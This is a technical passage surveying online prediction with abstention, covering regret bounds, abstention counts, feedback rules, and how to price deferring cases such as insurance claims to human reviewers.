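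Sawarni and colleagues also justify the bonus without an outside expert. Suppose outcomes may be worse once the policy is in use than they were in the data, with a total average shift of up to a over the two treatments. In the worst case, the whole shift falls on the treatment the policy chose, and the policy loses a. A policy that flips a fair coin uses each treatment half the time, so it loses only a/2. Guarding against the worst case is therefore equivalent to giving a bonus of a/2 for every coin flip.

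The experiments use synthetic data. In the first set, with p = 0.05, the abstaining policy beats the policy with the best estimated value in most configurations. But its score includes the bonus for each abstention, so the comparison partly reflects the reward scheme.

A second set of experiments avoids this problem by scoring only true outcomes. In these experiments, an existing policy decides the cases in which the new one abstains. The combined policy replaces the existing one only if a test on separate data indicates that the combination is better. Sawarni and colleagues compare this method with two versions of an earlier method for safe policy improvement and with a learner that never abstains. With 500 patients or fewer, the learner that never abstains does best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improves on the existing policy most often and by the largest average amount, while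 the rate of false improvements stays at or below the intended 5 percent.

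## How often the learner abstains

The regret bound limits the learner's total loss, in which a mistake counts 1 and an abstention counts c, but it doesn't separately limit the number of abstentions. Simple calculations show that a learner with bounded regret must abstain tens of thousands of times on some sequences and can abstain in almost every round on others. If each abstention sends a case to a person, the system's operator has to plan for both possibilities.

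### The fewest abstentions that bounded regret allows

Take the earlier example of fair coin flips and two experts, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. Each abstention saves 1/2 − c there, so a learner that abstains A times on average has an expected total loss of T/2 − (1/2 − c)A, while the better expert makes T/2 − √(T/(2π)) mistakes on average. If the learner's regret is at most R on every sequence, these two totals cannot differ by more than R, so

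A ≥ (√(T/(2π)) − R) / (1/2 − c).

The next table gives this minimum for a million rounds, with R set to Algorithm 1's guarantee for two experts. The last column gives the average number of times Algorithm 1 abstains on the same coin flips when it uses the largest learning rate its proof allows.

| Price c | Minimum number of abstentions | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,970 | 6,240 |
| 0.45 | 7,900 | 11,700 |
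| 0.49 | 38,100 | 54,000 |
| 0.499 | 225,000 | 390,000 |

A higher abstention cost leads to more abstentions here, because each one saves less, so the learner needs more of them to make up the same gap. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, a higher cost can only narrow the range of probabilities in which the forecaster abstains.

The minimum number of abstentions grows like √T. At c = 0.49, it is about 397,000 for 100 million rounds, about ten times as many as for a million, but its share of all rounds falls from 3.8 to 0.4 percent. The same inequality gives a lower bound on regret when abstentions are limited. With at most 10,000 abstentions in a million rounds at c = 0.49, a learner can save at most 100 by abstaining, so its regret is at least 299 on some sequence.

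Algorithm 1 abstains more than it has to on coin flips, and on average its total loss is about 141 lower than the better expert's. With the simpler learning rate of 0.02, it abstains about 103,000 times. Its probability of abstaining then falls to one half when one expert has made 55 more mistakes than the other, compared with 28 at the higher rate, so it abstains for longer after each tie.

### How many abstentions the bound permits

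The abstentions alone add cA to the learner's loss, and the total is at most L* + R, where L* is the number of mistakes that the best expert makes. Hence

A ≤ (L* + R) / c.

If one of two experts is always right, Algorithm 1 abstains at most about 36 times on average at c = 0.49, regardless of the number of rounds. If the better expert errs in 10 percent of a million rounds, the bound on the average number of abstentions is about 204,000. If that expert errs in 49 percent or more, the bound does not rule out abstaining in every round.

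Algorithm 1 comes close to abstaining in every round when the labels alternate between 0 and 1. With the two constant experts, c = 0.49 and a learning rate of 0.0395, the learner abstains in the first round because the weights are equal, and its loss is 0.49. The label is 0, so the expert who answers 0 now has 51 percent of the weight. In the second round, the learner abstains with probability 0.98 and otherwise answers 0, which is wrong, so its expected loss is 0.50. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle repeats.

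Over a million rounds, the learner abstains about 990,000 times and answers wrongly in the other 1 percent. Its regret is still excellent, because its total loss is about 495,000 while each expert makes 500,000 mistakes.

### Past a certain number, abstentions make the regret negative

The learner in this example abstains constantly, but it also finishes well ahead of both experts. The high-probability analysis by van der Hoeven and colleagues implies that these two things go together. Their bound on the expected regret of the AdaHedge version contains the negative term −(1 − 2c)B/4, where B is the expected number of abstentions. When the expected regret is zero or more, this term cannot outweigh the rest of the bound, which gives

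B ≤ 8 log N / (1 − 2c)² + (16 log N + 24) / (3(1 − 2c)).

This limit does not depend on T. For c = 0.49, it is about 14,400 abstentions with two experts and 56,600 with 16. Each abstention beyond the limit lowers the regret bound by a further (1 − 2c)/4, which is half the discount.

The minimum of about 38,000 abstentions on coin flips is consistent with this, because the learner's average regret on coin flips is negative. If B is the average number of abstentions, that regret is exactly 399 − 0.01B, and the AdaHedge bound limits it to about 72 − 0.005B. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains at least 65,000 times on average and finishes at least 254 ahead of the better expert on average.

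A learner can use this surplus by restarting. For curved losses, van der Hoeven and colleagues describe an algorithm that discards its weights and restarts whenever its regret bound reaches zero, and they note that their methods also apply to abstention. The learner can calculate B as it runs, so it could restart after about every 14,400 abstentions and compete with whichever expert is best from then on. Its total excess over all these successive experts would still be at most 72. Restarting does not reduce the number of abstentions.

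### Fewer abstentions through a lower learning rate

The alternating sequence also shows why the learner abstains so often. If the learner flipped a coin each time instead of abstaining, its total loss at a learning rate of 0.0395 would be about 504,900. This is 4,900 more than 500,000 because the learner leans slightly towards the label that is ahead, and that label is always wrong in the next round. Each abstention saves 0.01 compared with a coin flip, so the learner needs about 490,000 abstentions to offset the excess.

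With a learning rate of 0.0024, the standard choice for a million rounds without abstention, the learner leans much less and the excess is 294. About 28,000 abstentions would then keep the regret within the original guarantee. But if one expert is always right, this low rate makes the learner slow to favor that expert, and the regret is again close to 300. To limit abstentions on every sequence, the learner must therefore react slowly while the experts' records are close and quickly once one expert is clearly ahead.

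Aditya Bhaskara and colleagues constructed such a learner in *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, for a game in which the learner picks a point in a ball and incurs a linear loss. In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, and its ends correspond to the two constant experts. Points in between correspond to random answers, with 0 for a fair coin flip. Abstaining improves on the centre by α, which equals 1 − 2c in this translation. A regret of 2 in the ball corresponds to one mistake.

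Their algorithm has two parts.

- The first part chooses a point for the rounds in which the learner answers. In the one-dimensional game, this point is the lead of the more frequent label divided by √t, where t is the number of the round, and it is cut off at the end of the interval. The learner thus hardly leans at all when the lead is small compared with √t, and follows the leading label completely once the lead exceeds √t.
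- The second part sets the probability of abstaining. It raises the probability after rounds in which abstaining would have given a smaller loss than the chosen point, and lowers it after the others. The probability may never exceed (10/α)/√t.

Capping the probability keeps the expected number of abstentions below 20√T/α on every sequence, including the alternating one, but the regret bound then grows like (log T)/α instead of staying constant.

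Bhaskara and colleagues also prove that a learner that abstains far fewer than √T/α times has regret of order √T on some sequence. Their proof uses the coin-flip calculation with random vectors instead of coin flips, so their upper bound on abstentions has the same order as the minimum derived above. To get logarithmic regret, a deterministic learner must ask for information in far more rounds, at least on the order of T/log T, even if each request reveals the current loss function exactly.

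The constants are too large for ordinary use when the discount is small. At c = 0.49, the upper bound on abstentions is 750,000 in a million rounds and about 9.8 million in 100 million. The game must last more than about three billion rounds before the regret bound, converted into mistakes, is lower than the guarantee for a learner that must always answer.

### A fixed number of requests for help

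The ball setting includes the game with two opposite experts, but the method does not extend directly to N experts. Russo, Celli and colleagues point out in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) that its proof needs a domain with a curved boundary, which the set of mixtures of N experts lacks. They instead let the learner ask, in up to k of the T rounds, which expert will have the smallest loss in that round, and then follow that expert. Their motivating example is a platform that can send at most k posts to human reviewers and has to moderate the rest automatically. Each query counts against the budget of k but adds nothing to the loss.

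With N experts, T rounds and k queries, regret is at most of order √(T log N) or T log N / k, whichever is smaller. For 16 experts and a million rounds, the standard bound without queries is 1,177. The bound falls to 277 with 10,000 queries and to 28 with 100,000.

The learner simply picks its k rounds at random before the game and runs exponential weights with η = k/T in the others. Let D be the best expert's total loss minus the total that a learner would incur by following the best expert of each round separately. Without queries, the regret of exponential weights is at most

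( (log N)/η + ηD ) / (1 − η).

Queries occur in a share η of rounds, so the regret outside those rounds shrinks by the factor 1 − η, which cancels the denominator. In the query rounds, the learner beats the best fixed expert by ηD on average, which cancels the second term. This leaves (log N)/η, or T log N / k. As in Algorithm 1, the reduction in regret from outside help offsets the part of the regret that would otherwise force a lower learning rate.

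With two opposite experts, such a query always reveals the correct label, so on coin flips it saves half a mistake, compared with a hundredth for an abstention at 0.49, and about 800 queries close the gap of 399. Other environments are worse for this learner than coin flips, because it must decide whether to query before it sees the experts' predictions. Russo and colleagues show that in an environment where two experts seldom differ, most queries are wasted, and regret of order T/k is unavoidable once k is above the order of √T. This lower bound does not directly apply to the game of Neu and Zhivotovskiy, where the learner sees the predictions first and could save its queries for disagreements.

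The algorithm also does not work with a small discount, because it relies on asking at random times. That is harmless when the answer is always the best available, but abstaining at random times would add 0.49 to the loss even in rounds where all the experts agree and are right.

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) determines how much a limited number of queries helps a learner that normally sees only the loss of the action it chose, a case that Russo and colleagues had left open.

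### A limit on the share of abstentions

With independent data, a designer can limit the abstention rate directly. Shekhar and colleagues let the classifier abstain without penalty on at most a fraction δ of questions and minimise the probability that it answers wrongly. If the label probabilities are known, the best rule is again a cutoff, under which the classifier abstains on the questions whose probabilities are closest to 1/2, up to the fraction δ.

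A classifier that may abstain without penalty on up to 10 percent of questions follows Chow's rule with an effective penalty that depends on the data. If those 10 percent are the questions with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, the classifier abstains exactly as it would under a penalty of 0.45. But because it faces no actual penalty, it abstains on the full 10 percent even when nearly all questions are easy.

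The problem is harder with a limit on how often the learner abstains than with a fixed penalty for each abstention, since the learner has to estimate the cutoff. Unlabelled questions help, because the learner only needs to count how often it would abstain. The guarantee still requires a safety margin. With a million unlabelled questions the margin is 3.3 percentage points, so a learner allowed to abstain on 10 percent of questions would have to aim for 6.7 percent.

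The other difficulty is estimating the label probabilities. Shekhar and colleagues assume that these probabilities vary smoothly between similar questions, that few questions lie close to the cutoff, and that the region around the cutoff is not empty. Neu and Zhivotovskiy do not make any of these assumptions.

The coin-flip minimum does not apply to this problem, which has no comparator and no cost for abstaining. In the online game, the minimum grows like √T, while a limit set as a percentage of rounds grows like T, so any fixed percentage eventually exceeds the minimum. At c = 0.49, a 1 percent limit does so after about 16 million rounds.

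### A limit on mistakes instead

Some recent work limits the errors and minimises the abstentions. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) set a separate limit for each label, so a medical test could have one limit for missed illnesses and another for false alarms. They determine, up to logarithmic factors, how quickly the excess abstention can shrink as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), cases arrive one at a time, and the learner either predicts each label or requests it. The learner must keep its misclassification rate below a target throughout while requesting as few labels as possible.

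When an adversary chooses some of the questions, making slightly fewer mistakes can require many more abstentions, and vice versa. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* studies a stream of independent questions into which an adversary inserts its own. One fixed rule from a known class determines every label. Mistakes on any question count against the learner, but abstentions count only on the independent questions, and the learner cannot tell which those are.

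For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any number a between 0 and 1, every learner faces an adversary that forces either T^a/32 mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 abstentions on genuine questions. In a million rounds, a = 1/2 gives 31 mistakes or 500 abstentions, and a = 2/3 gives 312 mistakes or 50 abstentions. An earlier algorithm achieves the same trade-off for classes of VC dimension 1, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Counting each abstention on a genuine question as a fixed loss would not produce a fast rate, because with a = 1/2 the total loss is at least of order √T, even though the best rule makes no mistakes.

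## Comparators that may abstain and labels that stay hidden

In the game described so far, only the learner may abstain, and it sees the correct label after every round, even when it abstains. If the experts may also abstain at the same cost, no learner can keep its regret bounded. But if the experts must answer, a learner that doesn't see the label when it abstains can still keep its regret bounded by guessing occasionally.

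### An expert who always abstains

Suppose one expert always abstains, at a loss of c per round, where 0 < c < 1/2, and another always answers 1. The environment draws each label independently, and the label is 0 with probability c.

Answering 1 then has an expected loss of c, the same as abstaining, and answering 0 has a larger expected loss of 1 − c. Every learner therefore expects to lose at least cT. The abstaining expert loses exactly cT. The other expert makes one mistake for every 0, which is cT mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)T). The comparator is whichever of the two did better in hindsight, so its expected loss is lower, at about

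cT − √(c(1 − c)T / (2π)).

At c = 0.4, the gap is about 19.5 after 10,000 rounds and 195 after a million. As in the fair-coin example, every learner therefore has regret at least this large on some fixed sequence of labels.

With two experts who must answer, Algorithm 1 keeps its regret below 2 at the same abstention cost. When experts may abstain, lowering the cost to c = 0.1 does not restore the fast rate, and the gap after a million rounds is still about 120. Exponential weights guarantees regret of at most √(T log N / 2) whether or not the experts abstain, so √T is the right order when they may abstain.

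The discount doesn't help because it only improves on the average loss of two opposite answers. Two experts who give opposite answers have an average loss of 1/2 under either label, and abstaining has a smaller loss. If one expert abstains and the other answers 1, no action or mixture of actions has a lower loss than their average under both labels. Neu and Zhivotovskiy named the learner's extra action as a key factor behind the fast rate, and in this example the fast rate disappears without it.

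### How fair the standard is

A comparator that always answers is a natural standard when the experts are existing classifiers that always answer and the question is whether the learner does as well as the best of them. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* makes the same choice.

The best rule that always answers is a weak standard when c is small. Suppose half of a million questions are easy and the other half are fair coin flips. The best rule that always answers makes about 250,000 mistakes. A rule that abstains on the coin flips loses 245,000 at c = 0.49 but only 50,000 at c = 0.1. If all the experts give the same answers to the coin-flip questions, Algorithm 1 never abstains. Its regret is then zero, but at c = 0.1 its loss is 200,000 higher than that of the abstaining rule. Adding abstaining rules to the list of experts would be well worthwhile in this case, even with a regret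 of order √T.

A learner can also protect itself against both kinds of comparator. It runs AdaHedge, the version of exponential weights that tunes its own learning rate, but counts each abstention by an expert as a loss of c + s instead of c, where s is a small surcharge of at most 1 − 2c. If experts with a total weight share of u abstain, and shares of v and w stand behind the two answers, the learner abstains with probability u + 2 min(v, w) and otherwise gives the answer with more weight behind it. Compared with following a random expert, it saves su + (1 − 2c) min(v, w), which is at least s times the variance of the experts' losses. By the same argument as in van der Hoeven's proof, the regret against an expert who abstains A times is at most

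(log N)/s + (4/3) log N + 2 + sA.

With 16 experts, c = 0.4 and s = 0.01, this bound is 283 against an expert who always answers and 383 against one who abstains 10,000 times, however long the game lasts. The slow rate returns only against comparators whose abstentions grow in proportion to T, in which case the bound grows like √T with the best choice of s.

### Three rules for showing the label

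The other condition concerns when the learner sees the label. In *Online Learning with Abstention*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2018) consider a learner that sees the label only if it answers. In selective sampling, the learner decides each round whether to request the label, separately from whether it answers. The next table gives the regret a learner can guarantee against arbitrary labels under each feedback rule.

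| When the learner sees the label | Experts must answer | Experts may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | log N / (1 − 2c) | order √T |
| Only when it answers | 2 log N / (1 − 2c) | order √T |
| On request, in a random share q of rounds | log N / (q(1 − 2c)) | order √T |

The fast rate is impossible throughout the last column, because the example with the abstaining expert applies even to a learner that sees every label. Small changes to Algorithm 1 give the bounds for missing labels in the middle column.

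### Labels hidden after an abstention

Cortes and colleagues motivate their rule with a spoken assistant that may ask the user to rephrase a question, and with a doctor who may order laboratory tests instead of making a diagnosis. (The tests would often reveal the diagnosis, so this example better fits a different rule, in which abstaining reveals the label.) Their experts may abstain, and the learner follows one expert in each round.

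We can describe the feedback as a graph with one node per expert. An arrow from expert i to expert j means that a learner who follows i finds out j's loss. If i answers, the learner sees the label and can work out every expert's loss, so arrows run from i to all experts. If i abstains, the learner knows only the losses of the abstaining experts, which are all c. The arrows depend on which experts abstain, so they can change with each question.

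The algorithm, EXP3-ABS, is exponential weights with a correction for missing losses. An abstaining expert's loss is always known, but an answering expert's loss is revealed only with probability P, the total weight share of the experts who answer. When that loss is revealed, the algorithm divides it by P. For example, if experts with half of the weight answer, an observed mistake counts as 2. This correction makes every expert's estimated loss correct on average.

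The correction makes the estimates more variable. In the regret bound, the answering experts add at most 1 per round to the variance term and the abstaining experts at most c², which gives

regret ≤ (log N)/η + ηT(1 + c²)/2.

The best learning rate reduces this to √(2(1 + c²) T log N). With 16 experts, c = 0.49 and a million rounds, the bound is about 2,620, compared with 1,177 for exponential weights when every label is revealed. A standard bandit algorithm, which learns only the loss of the expert it follows, has a bound that grows with √N instead of √(log N).

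Cortes and colleagues also study infinite families of experts, where each expert uses one smooth function to answer and another to decide when to abstain. For questions described by d numbers, the regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus the number of questions near the best expert's boundary between answering and abstaining. With d = 2, the first term grows like T^(3/4).

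Neu and Zhivotovskiy said it was unclear whether these techniques could be refined to give fast rates. If the experts may abstain, the example above rules this out. If they must answer, the fast rate is possible, but Algorithm 1 does not achieve it without changes. Suppose one expert always answers 0 and another always answers 1. The weights start equal, so the learner abstains and sees no label. The weights therefore stay equal, and the learner abstains in every later round. If one of the experts is always right, the regret at c = 0.49 is 490,000 after a million rounds.

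Adding a fair coin flip fixes Algorithm 1. Whenever the algorithm would abstain, the learner flips the coin, abstains on heads and guesses a label at random on tails. If m is the share of the weight on the minority answer, the learner abstains with probability m instead of 2m. It therefore sees the label with probability 1 − m, which is at least 1/2, and divides each observed loss by 1 − m.

The guesses halve the saving from abstention, to (1 − 2c)m/2. The division raises the mixability gap, the amount by which the loss of plain exponential weights exceeds the mix loss, from about (η/2)m(1 − m) to about (η/2)m. With η = (1 − 2c)/2, the saving is exactly ηm, while the gap never exceeds 0.72ηm, even with the small terms included. The learner's expected loss therefore stays below the expected mix loss in every round, and

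regret ≤ 2 log N / (1 − 2c).

For 16 experts at c = 0.49, this is 277, twice the bound for Algorithm 1 with the simple learning rate and every label.

### Biased estimates with independent data

If the questions and labels are independent draws from one distribution, a learner can try to identify the expert with the smallest expected loss. A standard method, UCB, follows the expert with the lowest plausible loss, calculated as the average observed loss minus a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate. Cortes and colleagues found that using all the extra observations from the feedback graph can mislead the learner.

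Suppose the questions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and c = 0.2. Expert A errs on 30 percent of the questions below 1/2 and abstains on the others, so its expected loss is 0.25. Expert B always answers, and errs on 40 percent of the questions below 1/2 and none of the others. Its expected loss is 0.2, so it is the better expert. But while the learner follows A, it sees labels only for questions below 1/2, so its estimate of B's loss settles near 0.4 and it does not switch. It loses 0.05 more per round than B, or about 500 in 10,000 rounds.

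A safe solution is to use an observation of B only if B abstains on every question where A abstains. The missing labels then cannot distort the estimate. Under this restriction, the regret is at most of order log T times a factor that grows as Δ shrinks, where Δ is the gap between the best expert's expected loss and that of the others. For a single inferior expert, the bound is of order (log T)/Δ. This is consistent with the √T lower bound because Δ can be as small as 1/√T.

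The restriction discards many harmless observations, so Cortes and colleagues developed UCB-GT, which relaxes it. The learner estimates from the questions alone how often A abstains while B answers. If this is rare enough, the learner updates B whenever it follows A, and assumes that B was right if the label is missing. The resulting error is small because such rounds are rare, and the regret bound keeps the same form.

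Cortes and colleagues tested UCB-GT on ten datasets, using 10,000 rounds and abstention costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They combined 100 random linear classifiers with 21 abstention rules to make 2,100 experts. UCB-GT had lower regret than both plain UCB and the version with the safe restriction on every dataset and at every cost. On most datasets, its regret was close to that of a learner that always sees the label. Its graph had between one and three million arrows, compared with about 200,000 under the safe restriction. The data were independent draws, so the experiments do not test the method against changing or adversarial labels.

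### Feedback only on the answer given

In many applications, the learner finds out only whether its answer was right. With two labels, this reveals the correct one, so the label stays hidden only when the learner abstains. With more than two labels, a wrong answer can leave several possibilities for the correct label.

*Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with K possible answers. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, and every answer earns a reward between −1 and 1, which the environment fixes before the game. A game in which abstaining incurs a loss of c can be converted to this one by defining the reward as c minus the loss. Because the experts may abstain, regret of order √T is unavoidable.

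The improvement is in the comparator. Suppose ten experts each answer a different tenth of the questions and abstain on the rest. Together they form one rule that answers everything. The older algorithm EXP4 competes only with weighted averages of the experts, and an equal average of these ten earns a tenth of the combined rule's reward. The new algorithm, CBA, competes with the combined rule itself. If the learner can choose from N groups of questions, its expected reward falls short of that of the best M non-overlapping groups, each with its own fixed answer, by at most

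√(2M(6K + 1) T log N).

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The model produces an answer with a confidence score, and the learner shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. A user then marks the answer as right or wrong. The user may be an adversary who adapts to the learner's earlier decisions. The experts are 1,000 possible thresholds, and the learner aims to keep the error rate among shown answers close to a target α.

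Apart from a common factor, their loss function charges 1 for a wrong answer and α + 1/√T for an abstention. One of the thresholds always abstains, so its total loss is αT + √T. A learner with regret R in these units cannot lose more than R above that, which gives

wrong answers ≤ α × (answers shown) + (answers shown)/√T + R.

The error guarantee thus comes from competing with an expert who always abstains. Competing with this expert also rules out a fast rate, because another threshold gives an expert who always answers, and the two experts recreate the opening example.

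The algorithm's regret is of order √(T log H) for H thresholds. A bandit method that learns only about the threshold it used would have an extra factor of √H, about 32 for 1,000 thresholds. The algorithm avoids this factor because each observation covers every threshold that would have led to the same decision. These are the thresholds below the score if the learner shows an answer, and those above it if the learner abstains.

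The guarantee limits abstentions only if some threshold has an error rate clearly below α. If the model's error rate is exactly α at every score, a learner that always abstains has a loss only √T higher than one that always answers, which is within the regret bound.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 rounds with a target error rate of 0.10, GPT-5.4 erred at a rate of about 0.19 without abstention and 0.11 with it. In another test with the same target and 60,000 rounds, Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of questions. The error rate was 0.070 when 20 percent of the questions came from the harder set and 0.138 when 80 percent did, so it can be well above the target even after a long run.

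### Labels on request

If requesting labels adds nothing to the loss, a learner can request each label with probability q, divide the observed losses by q and run Algorithm 1 with learning rate q(1 − 2c). The expected mix loss in each round is then the same as for Algorithm 1 with rate 1 − 2c, and the regret is at most log N / (q(1 − 2c)). With 16 experts, c = 0.49 and q = 0.1, the regret is at most 1,386, however long the game lasts.

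Requesting labels at random takes no account of how useful each one would be. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) describes earlier methods, supported by numerical tests, that request labels when the experts disagree most. Van der Hoeven and colleagues proved a bound for a related idea under strongly convex losses. For each expert, their learner sums the squared differences between its own forecasts and the expert's, and it requests fewer labels once even the smallest total is large. By then its regret is low enough that the bound remains of order log N despite the missing labels. A learner whose forecasts stay close to one expert's does not lower its regret in this way, so it keeps requesting every label. The paper does not work out the corresponding bound for abstention.

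Other results assume more about the labels. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), an adversary may choose the questions, but the labels come from a probability model in a known class. Zhu and Nowak assume independent data. They count label requests as well as regret, and they measure regret against a classifier that always answers.

Requesting a label may also incur a loss. *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* (2021) notes that for some feedback rules, including label-efficient classification, the best possible regret grows like T^(2/3). It obtains a √T rate by measuring the comparator with a larger surrogate loss.

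In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), the learner sees the label only when it abstains. The paper counts mistakes and abstentions separately, but its feedback rule can also be used with a fixed abstention cost c. Bounded regret is then impossible, even if the experts must answer. Suppose expert A has been right in the first s rounds and expert B wrong. A learner that keeps following A sees no labels, so it would not notice if A were wrong and B right in the next 2s rounds. B would then have made s mistakes and the learner 2s. To keep its regret small if this happens, the learner must depart from A at least once between rounds s and 3s with probability close to 1/2 or higher, even when A is always right. In that case, each departure adds at least c to the regret. A game of T rounds contains about log₃ T such stretches, so the regret grows at least in proportion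 to c log T. A learner that makes extra random abstentions can achieve regret of order √T, but it is unclear whether logarithmic regret is possible.

The learner in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* also sees a label only if it does not predict. Requesting a label means paying for a test for an illness, and the error rate must not exceed α at any time, with probability at least 1 − δ. Patients are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, and their probability of illness follows a logistic model with unknown weights.

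The comparator in this problem also tests patients. It is given the logistic model and the distribution of patients, and it tests those whose probability of illness is closest to 1/2, just enough of them to keep the expected error rate at the limit α. The learner, called SCOUT, estimates both the model and the cutoff for testing, and adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in its estimates. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, and SCOUT uses on the order of √T more tests than the comparator, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with two and eight patient characteristics, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and approached it without crossing it. The comparator's error rate often exceeded the limit, because the comparator satisfies it only on average.

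## Setting the price when a human takes the hard cases

So far the abstention price c has been a given number. When a person decides the cases that the learner passes on, c depends on that person's time and mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs M, whoever makes it, the human's time costs h per case, and the human errs on a fraction e of the cases. A deferred case then costs h + eM on average. Dividing by M gives the price in units of one mistake:

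c = e + h/M.

For example, suppose a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs $200, a review costs $20, and reviewers err on 8 percent of claims. Then c = 0.08 + 20/200 = 0.18, and under Chow's rule the system should defer a claim when its confidence in the likelier answer is below 82 percent.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as deferral to a single decision-maker at a constant cost, which can reflect either the resources used or the quality of the decisions. Very different reviewers can therefore have the same price. For example, a price of 0.49 fits both an unpaid reviewer who is wrong 49 percent of the time and one who is wrong 8 percent of the time but charges $82 per claim.

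The next table keeps the $20 review and the 8 percent error rate and varies the cost of a mistake. The regret bounds are for Algorithm 1 with 16 experts and a learning rate of 1 − 2c.

| Cost of a mistake | Price c | Defer below a confidence of | Regret bound in mistakes | Regret bound in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.58 | never defer | none | none |
| $50 | 0.48 | 52% | 69.3 | 3,466 |
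| $100 | 0.28 | 72% | 6.3 | 630 |
| $200 | 0.18 | 82% | 4.3 | 866 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 3.5 | 3,466 |

The price reaches 1/2 when the cost of a mistake falls to h/(1/2 − e), which is $47.62 here. If a mistake costs $40, a review costs $23.20 on average, including the reviewer's mistakes, while a coin flip costs $20. Abstention then gives no fast rate, and the system should decide every claim itself. The confidence threshold never rises above 92 percent, however expensive mistakes become, because the reviewers are right only 92 percent of the time.

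### The error rate on deferred cases

The rate e in the formula is the human's error rate on the deferred cases, which can be very different from their average error rate over all cases. Suppose 90 percent of claims are simple and 10 percent are difficult, and reviewers err on 4 percent of the simple ones and 44 percent of the difficult ones. Their average error rate is 8 percent, which would give a price of 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. But if the system defers only the difficult claims, the price is 0.44 + 0.10 = 0.54, which is higher than the expected loss of 0.5 from random guessing.

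The average can also be too high a price for some of the system's hardest claims, because a reviewer who can phone the claimant may find them easy.

The price may also depend on which claims the system defers. With a higher confidence threshold, the system also defers easier claims, so the reviewers' average error rate falls even though their error rate on difficult claims is unchanged. To decide whether to defer a particular kind of claim, the operator needs the reviewers' error rate on that kind. The regret bound still holds if c is at least the expected price of every deferred case, whichever label is correct, because a price below c can only reduce the learner's loss.

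An operator can estimate e by auditing a random sample of deferred cases whose correct answers later become known. With 400 audited cases and an error rate near 8 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a price is near 0.18. Confirming a small discount takes more cases. If reviews are free and reviewers err on 49 percent of the deferred cases, the operator needs about 10,000 audited cases to make the gap between 0.49 and 0.50 twice the standard error.

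### What a wrong price does

If the learner assumes a price of c and the true price is c′, its total loss is higher than it calculated by

(c′ − c) × number of abstentions.

Underestimating the price can greatly increase regret. On the earlier sequence of alternating labels, a learner that assumes a price of 0.49 abstains about 990,000 times in a million rounds, and its regret is about −5,000 if that price is correct. If the true price is 0.52, the abstentions add another 29,700 to its loss and raise its regret to about 24,700. A learner given the true price would never have abstained, and exponential weights would have kept its regret below 589.

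Underestimating the price can remove the fast rate even if the true price is below 1/2. Suppose the true price is 0.48, but the learner assumes 0.4 and so uses a learning rate of 0.2. On the alternating sequence, its regret grows by about 0.012 every two rounds, or about 5,900 over a million rounds. With the correct price, its learning rate would have been 0.04 and its regret at most 17.3 on every sequence.

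An overestimate does much less harm. If the learner assumes 0.48 and the true price is 0.4, its learning rate is still valid but lower than necessary, so the bound is 17.3 instead of 3.5, however long the game lasts. An operator who is unsure of the price should therefore assume a value near the top of the plausible range.

The AdaHedge version of the algorithm doesn't use the price, so a wrong estimate cannot affect it while the true price c′ is below 1/2. But if c′ is above 1/2, the algorithm still abstains as often as before, and each abstention loses c′ − 1/2 compared with a coin flip.

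When the label probabilities are known and the price of a deferral is set too low, most of the loss beyond what was planned may be unavoidable. Suppose a system handles 10,000 claims, with its confidence spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, and a mistake costs $200. If the system assumes that a deferral costs 0.18 times as much as a mistake, it defers the 6,400 claims on which its confidence is below 82 percent. If the true figure is 0.30, those deferrals cost $153,600 more than planned. With the right price, the system would have answered the 2,400 claims on which its confidence was between 70 and 82 percent. Its average error rate on those is 24 percent, so answering them would have saved 0.06 of the cost of a mistake per claim, or $28,800 in total. The total cost would still have been $124,800 more than planned.

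### False alarms and misses

With a single M, all mistakes cost the same. Suppose instead that paying a fraudulent claim (a miss) costs $1,000 and refusing an honest one (a false alarm) costs $100. If the probability of fraud is p, the expected cost is 1,000p for paying the claim and 100(1 − p) for refusing it, so without reviewers the system should refuse when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

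If reviewers charge $20 and err on 8 percent of fraudulent claims and 8 percent of honest ones, a review costs $100 on average for a fraudulent claim and $28 for an honest one. Reviewing a claim that has probability p of being fraudulent therefore has an expected cost of 28 + 72p dollars. Review is the cheapest option when p is between 3.0 and 41.9 percent. When either mistake cost $200, the range was 18 to 82 percent. The new range is much lower because even a small chance of fraud makes it risky to pay without a review.

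With unequal costs, deferral has two prices, each measured in the mistake that is possible for that label:

c₁ = e₁ + h/(cost of a miss), c₀ = e₀ + h/(cost of a false alarm).

Here e₁ and e₀ are the human's error rates on the two labels, so c₁ = 0.10 and c₀ = 0.28. Deferral is the best choice for some value of p exactly when the average of the two prices, c₁ and c₀, is below 1/2. In the example, the average is 0.19.

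The same condition determines whether a fast rate is possible online. If every claim is fraudulent with probability 1/11, paying and refusing both cost $90.91 on average. When the average of the two prices is 1/2 or more, deferring costs at least as much as either, so random fluctuations make regret of order √T unavoidable, as in the fair-coin example.

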